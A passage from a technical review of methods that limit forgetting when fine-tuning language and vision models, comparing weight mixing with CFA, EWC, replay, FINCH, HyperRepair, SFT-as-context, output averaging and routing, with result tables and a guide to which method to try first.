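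CFA adds a penalty when the model's predictions move away from the base model's on a fixed set of texts. These texts are 1,280 strings of random tokens, so CFA needs no old data. Before training, the base model reads each string once and predicts the next token at every position. Inside the model, a list of numbers called an embedding represents each token. The program averages these lists, weighted by the predicted probabilities, and stores the result, e0. If e(θ) is the same average for the model in training, the penalty at one position is

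w·‖e(θ) − e0‖²

where w is larger if the base model hesitated between a few plausible tokens. Moving probability from one word to a near-synonym changes the average very little, so it costs little. The penalty adds about 11% to the time of each training step.

Random strings can protect real skills because both depend on the same weights. Kumar and colleagues prove that, to second order, a penalty of ε on the random strings limits the drift on a skill to κε. Here κ is the largest ratio of the skill's curvature to the strings' curvature in any direction in which training moves the weights. If one of those directions affects the skill but not the strings, κ is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the drift. Random strings also can't resolve a conflict between the new task and a closely related old skill.

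#### How an average hides a collapse

To measure forgetting, Kumar and colleagues compute the relative change on each of ten old tests, (new score − base score) / base score. The worst-k score is the mean of the k lowest changes, so worst-1 is the lowest change on any test and worst-10 is the average over all ten.

In one navigation run without CFA, CountBenchQA fell by 40.5%, and the next-largest drops were 13.4% and 10.1%. Worst-1 was therefore −40.5%, and worst-3, the average of the three, was −21.3%. The average over all ten tests was still +0.4% because other scores rose by as much as 26.3%. Among the 68 runs that learned their new task well enough to count, 20 lost more than 20% on at least one test even though their average change was better than −5%.

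The worst-1 score has a weakness, because the lowest of ten noisy scores is usually low partly by chance. The mix at α = 0.1 scores −5.7%, but this comes from a drop of 1.6 points on a test with a standard error of 2.8 points.

#### A barrier or a poor trade-off?

The last two columns below follow from the published scores. RealWorldQA asks questions about everyday photographs.

| Model | Navigation (%) | CountBenchQA (%) | RealWorldQA (%) | Mean of ten old tests (%) | Worst-1 (%) |
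|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.5 | 82.5 | 58.4 | 50.8 | – |
| α = 0.2 | 12.5 | 82.3 | 57.4 | 53.4 | −2 |
| α = 0.4 | 19.9 | 82.1 | 51.2 | 53.9 | −12 |
| α = 0.5 | 55.3 | 78.6 | 38.3 | 53.5 | −34 |
| α = 0.6 | 71.5 | 74.1 | 57.6 | 53.8 | −10 |
| α = 0.9 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 59.5 | 53.0 | −14 |
| Fine-tuned model | 78.7 | 71.3 | 59.2 | 52.1 | −28 |
| CFA | 87.0 | 79.6 | 57.1 | 54.4 | −3.5 |

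CFA reached 86.95% on navigation, more than 15 points above the best mix, and also kept more of the original performance on CountBenchQA. Kumar and colleagues attribute mixing's lower scores to its assumption that the loss landscape between the two models is convex. They argue that any step towards the base model loses some of the new skill.

Their table only partly supports this. At α = 0.5, seven of the ten old tests score higher than at either end of the path, and navigation accuracy rises as α falls from 0.9 to 0.6, which moves the mix towards the base model. But RealWorldQA falls 20 points below the straight line at α = 0.5, far more than its standard error of about 3.5, and navigation accuracy jumps by 35 points between α = 0.4 and 0.5. A sudden change in how the model formats its answers could cause both, as it did in the mixes of instruct and thinking models, but checking this would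 require reading the answers. The table gives accuracy and not loss, so the size of any loss barrier is unknown.

The best mix lies beyond the dip, and its result comes instead from a poor trade-off, because the CountBenchQA score falls over the same range of α in which navigation improves. Someone who valued these two skills equally would do better with the unmixed model, which averages 75.0%, compared with 72.8% for the mix at α = 0.6.

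About 8 of the 15 points separating CFA from the best mix come from better training, because CFA also beat the fine-tuned model that went into the mix. Only the other 7 come from mixing itself. The sweep also covers only one task and one model size. With the 4-billion-weight version, ordinary reinforcement learning on navigation lowered the score on the old test that suffered most by only about 1% to 2%, so mixing has little to repair there.

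CFA has good results across a wider range of tests. Across three tasks and three model sizes, its worst-1 score never fell below −9.1%, while every rival tested on all the combinations lost at least 36% in at least one of them. CFA also works with ordinary fine-tuning on worked answers. On a set of medical questions, it improved the worst-1 score from −78.8% to −9.1% but lowered new-task accuracy from 95.1% to 92.5%.

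### Protecting old skills during fine-tuning

#### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the penalty on moving away from the base model, with strength λ and with the Fisher information F_k as each weight's importance to the old task:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2)·Σ F_k·(θ_k − θ0_k)²

EWC trains on the real new-task loss, so it can reach points that no average of the two models can. In the example with losses u² and (u + v − 1)², only u matters to the old task, so EWC keeps u at 0 and moves v to 1, which is the joint solution. If the new-task loss were a separate parabola for each weight, EWC would end at a Fisher-weighted average like the one mode-IMM computes.

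EWC's weakness is that F_k describes the loss only near the base model. Kumar and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning moved the weights out of the region where this approximation is reliable within about the first 120 of 600 steps. EWC reached 51.1% on navigation and lost 17% on its worst old test, and the mix at α = 0.6 did better on both. When the 4-billion-weight model learned the medical questions with EWC, its accuracy on questions about scanned documents fell from 64.4% to 3.8%. EWC did better with CLIP, where Ilharco and colleagues found that it slightly outperformed every mix on two of three tasks.

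#### Replay

Replay uses old data during the new training. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, add a second term to the loss:

L_total = L_new + λ·L_replay

Their preferred L_replay is the KL divergence between the base model's and the current model's predictions on old text. It penalizes only changes in the predictions, so the model doesn't have to learn anything from that text.

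If the old text is unavailable, the base model can write a substitute. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a text. Although it is a chat model, it produced passages like those in pretraining data, including the title of a medical trial and the first lines of a program. They then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. With the KL penalty, it lost almost nothing on three tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty worked equally well on the model's own text and on another developer's pretraining data. But training the model to predict that other data directly made it forget more than using no replay.

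Replay can't help a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained two language models with 6 million weights mainly on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. The one pretrained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The other was pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight, and it got worse at English whenever it got better at Spanish. This limit should also apply to mixing and to any other method that produces one network of the same size.

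A separate experiment on mathematics found that replay caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning or LoRA, but it didn't include mixing. Other researchers compared replay with mixing directly and found smaller differences. Kleiman and colleagues found that replay preserved slightly more ability in mathematics than repeated mixing did, but slightly less in law. Lin and colleagues found that, after RLHF, replay was better than mixing on reading comprehension only.

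#### A learning rate that follows the loss

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* proves that the forgetting in one small training step is at most proportional to η·√L, where η is the learning rate and L is the current training loss. Its method, FINCH, therefore sets η in proportion to 1/√L, up to a maximum, so the model takes small steps while the loss is high. FINCH needs no old data and no penalty term.

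In the paper's main test, two language models learned facts about 200 invented authors. Each cell gives the percent accuracy on the new facts, then the average change in points on four old tests.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 / −9.6 | 83.3 / −9.0 |
| Halfway mix | 82.5 / −15.7 | 80.8 / −20.2 |
| Equal pull on all weights | 83.5 / −5.4 | 82.8 / −6.4 |
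| LoRA | 82.3 / −7.4 | 82.0 / −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3 / +0.1 | 84.3 / −1.2 |

Surprisingly, the halfway mix forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning. A barrier could explain this, but so could how the researchers chose the settings. They tried several learning rates for each method and kept the run with the best accuracy on the new task. Because a halfway mix keeps only half of each change to the weights, this rule may have selected a higher learning rate for mixing than for ordinary fine-tuning. They also kept α at 0.5. The result is a good reason to test a halfway mix before using it, but it doesn't show how well mixing the ordinary run with a tuned α would have done.

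### Working with finished models

#### HyperRepair

A developer who downloads a fine-tuned model often can't repeat its training. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave such a model's weights alone and attach a small side network, which adds about 0.13% to the number of weights. The side network reads the model's internal features and computes a correction, c(x), to its final ones, h(x):

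h_repaired(x) = h(x) + g(x)·c(x)

The gate g(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt. Training pushes it towards 1 on general questions and towards 0 on questions from the new domain, where the fine-tuned model's answers should stay the same. A single mix of weights can't adjust to the prompt in this way, because it is the same for every prompt.

A second network, the hypernetwork, generates the side network's weights from a record of how fine-tuning changed the model's features on 150 general prompts. The researchers trained the hypernetwork on models fine-tuned for nine domains and tested it on models for three others. Repairing a new model took less than a minute.

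Qwen2.5-7B averaged 63.3 on 15 general tests before fine-tuning, 54.0 after fine-tuning and 61.2 after repair. The best competing method, which prunes some of the changes made by fine-tuning, reached 57.0. Across both base models tested, the repaired models kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' scores in the domains they were fine-tuned for.

Part of the recovery may be new learning, because the researchers trained the side networks and the hypernetwork on training examples for the same 15 tests. On one test, a repaired model scored 70.4%, compared with 51.4% for the base model. The comparison also leaves out plain weight mixing, so it doesn't show how much the side networks and hypernetwork improve on it.

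#### The fine-tuned model's answer as context

In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), the fine-tuned model answers the question first. The base model then writes the final reply, given the question, that answer and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. The method needs no training and no access to the weights.

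The tests covered 19 pairs of models: eight for mathematics, eight for programming and three for estimating the nutrients in a meal. The table gives averages over the pairs in each field.

| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Both in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| IFEval, mathematics pairs (%) | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming (%) | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
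| IFEval, programming pairs (%) | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| Meals not described in English: average error (lower is better) | 85.6 | 59.6 | 63.6 |
| The same meals: reply in the right language (%) | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

The comparison is with the two original models, not with a mix. Still, keeping about 95% of the gain on AIME and recovering 92% of the lost instruction following would be a very good result for any single network. The remaining errors depend on the base model's ability. In the mathematics pairs, a 7-billion-weight base model often copied out only the final answer and ignored instructions about format. A 32-billion-weight model did this far less.

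The two models don't have to be related. Gemini 3.5 Flash's average error on English meal descriptions fell from 17.44 to 14.08 when it was given answers from a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B as context, a lower error than either model had alone. These two models can't be mixed because their weights don't correspond.

#### Output averaging and routing

Averaging the two models' predicted probabilities avoids the path between their weights altogether. If the models give the right token probabilities of p0 and p1, the loss of the average satisfies

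−log[(1−α)·p0 + α·p1] ≤ −(1−α)·log p0 − α·log p1

so it never rises above the straight line between the two losses, for any two models. For example, with p0 = 0.9, p1 = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the loss is 0.69, while the mean of the two separate losses is 1.20. Weight mixing has no such guarantee. The price is running both networks for every token. Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning, two methods that Tang and colleagues describe, also combine token probabilities or scores while the model writes.

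Routing sends each question to one of the models. It needs storage for both but runs only one at a time, and with LoRA the router only has to switch the adapter on or off. If users choose the task themselves, for instance by opening a customer-support page, the system doesn't have to predict it, and each task gets the full accuracy of the model that is better at it. A router can't help when one question needs both skills. For the meal descriptions above, it would have to choose between a good estimate in the wrong language and a poor one in the right language. CPR, another 2026 method, partly avoids this by choosing between the models during the answer instead of once per question.

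### The case for mixing

| Method | Old data | New training | At run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight mixing | A few tests, to choose α | None | One model |
| EWC | Examples for measuring importance | A new fine-tuning run | One model |
| Replay | Old text, or text from the base model | A new fine-tuning run | One model |
| CFA or FINCH | None | A new fine-tuning run | One model |
| HyperRepair | Training examples of general skills | Once for each base model | One model and a side network |
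| SFT-as-context | None | None | Both models, one after the other |
| Output averaging | A few tests, to choose α | None | Both models |
| Routing | Examples of both tasks, unless the user chooses | A small router, or none | Two stored models, one in use |

Mixing is the only method in the table that needs no new training and nothing extra at run time. It also lets a developer change the balance between the two tasks later without retraining.

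In Kumar and colleagues' navigation comparison, mixing at α = 0.6 had a worst-1 score of −10%, better than every other method except CFA. EWC scored −17%, a KL penalty on the task's own prompts scored −33%, and a version of CFA that used real examples instead of random strings scored −14%. However, two of those models learned navigation much better than the mix, with accuracies of about 85%. For CLIP, early stopping and L2 penalties gave no better trade-offs than PAINT.

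Mixing can also follow most of the other methods, because a model trained with CFA, FINCH, EWC or replay still starts from the base model, and each of its weights has a counterpart there. Ilharco and colleagues used mixing to improve a model trained with learning without forgetting. Kumar and colleagues mixed only their ordinary fine-tuned model, so mixing the CFA model with its base is an obvious next test. The gain may be small, since a better-protected model has less forgetting to undo. But in PEFT-Arena, OFT forgot much less than full fine-tuning, and moving its weights part of the way back to the base model still raised its general score.

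When the weights that solve both tasks are not on the line between the original and fine-tuned weights, no value of α will produce them. MC-SGD can search for them with a few stored examples, and the training methods above can also reach weights off that line.

### Which method to try first

| Situation | Method | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two finished models are available, and one must do everything | Weight mixing | With the largest CLIP model, Ilharco and colleagues gained 15 to 60 points on new tasks for less than one point of ImageNet accuracy |
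| Fine-tuning can be repeated, but there is no old data | CFA or FINCH | CFA beat the best mix by 15 points on navigation and lost less on its worst old test (Kumar and colleagues); FINCH learned new facts with almost no loss on Qwen3-4B (*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*) |
| Fine-tuning can be repeated, and old text exists or the base model can write it | Replay with a KL penalty | A chat model learned Verilog with almost no loss of general knowledge (Marek and colleagues) |
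| A small model has already trained on a very large amount of text | A larger base model, or two separate models | After 17,000 tokens per weight, a small model could learn Spanish only by losing English (Marek and colleagues) |
| Many fine-tuned models share one base model | HyperRepair | The general average rose from 54.0 to 61.2 on domains the hypernetwork had not seen (Tang and colleagues) |
| One question can need both skills, and running two models is affordable | SFT-as-context | Replies about meals were in the right language 73.7% of the time and kept most of the gain in accuracy (Tang and colleagues) |
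| The task is known before the question arrives | Routing | Choosing the right specialist would give 56.0% on AIME and 71.3% on IFEval, slightly more than using both models in turn (Tang and colleagues) |
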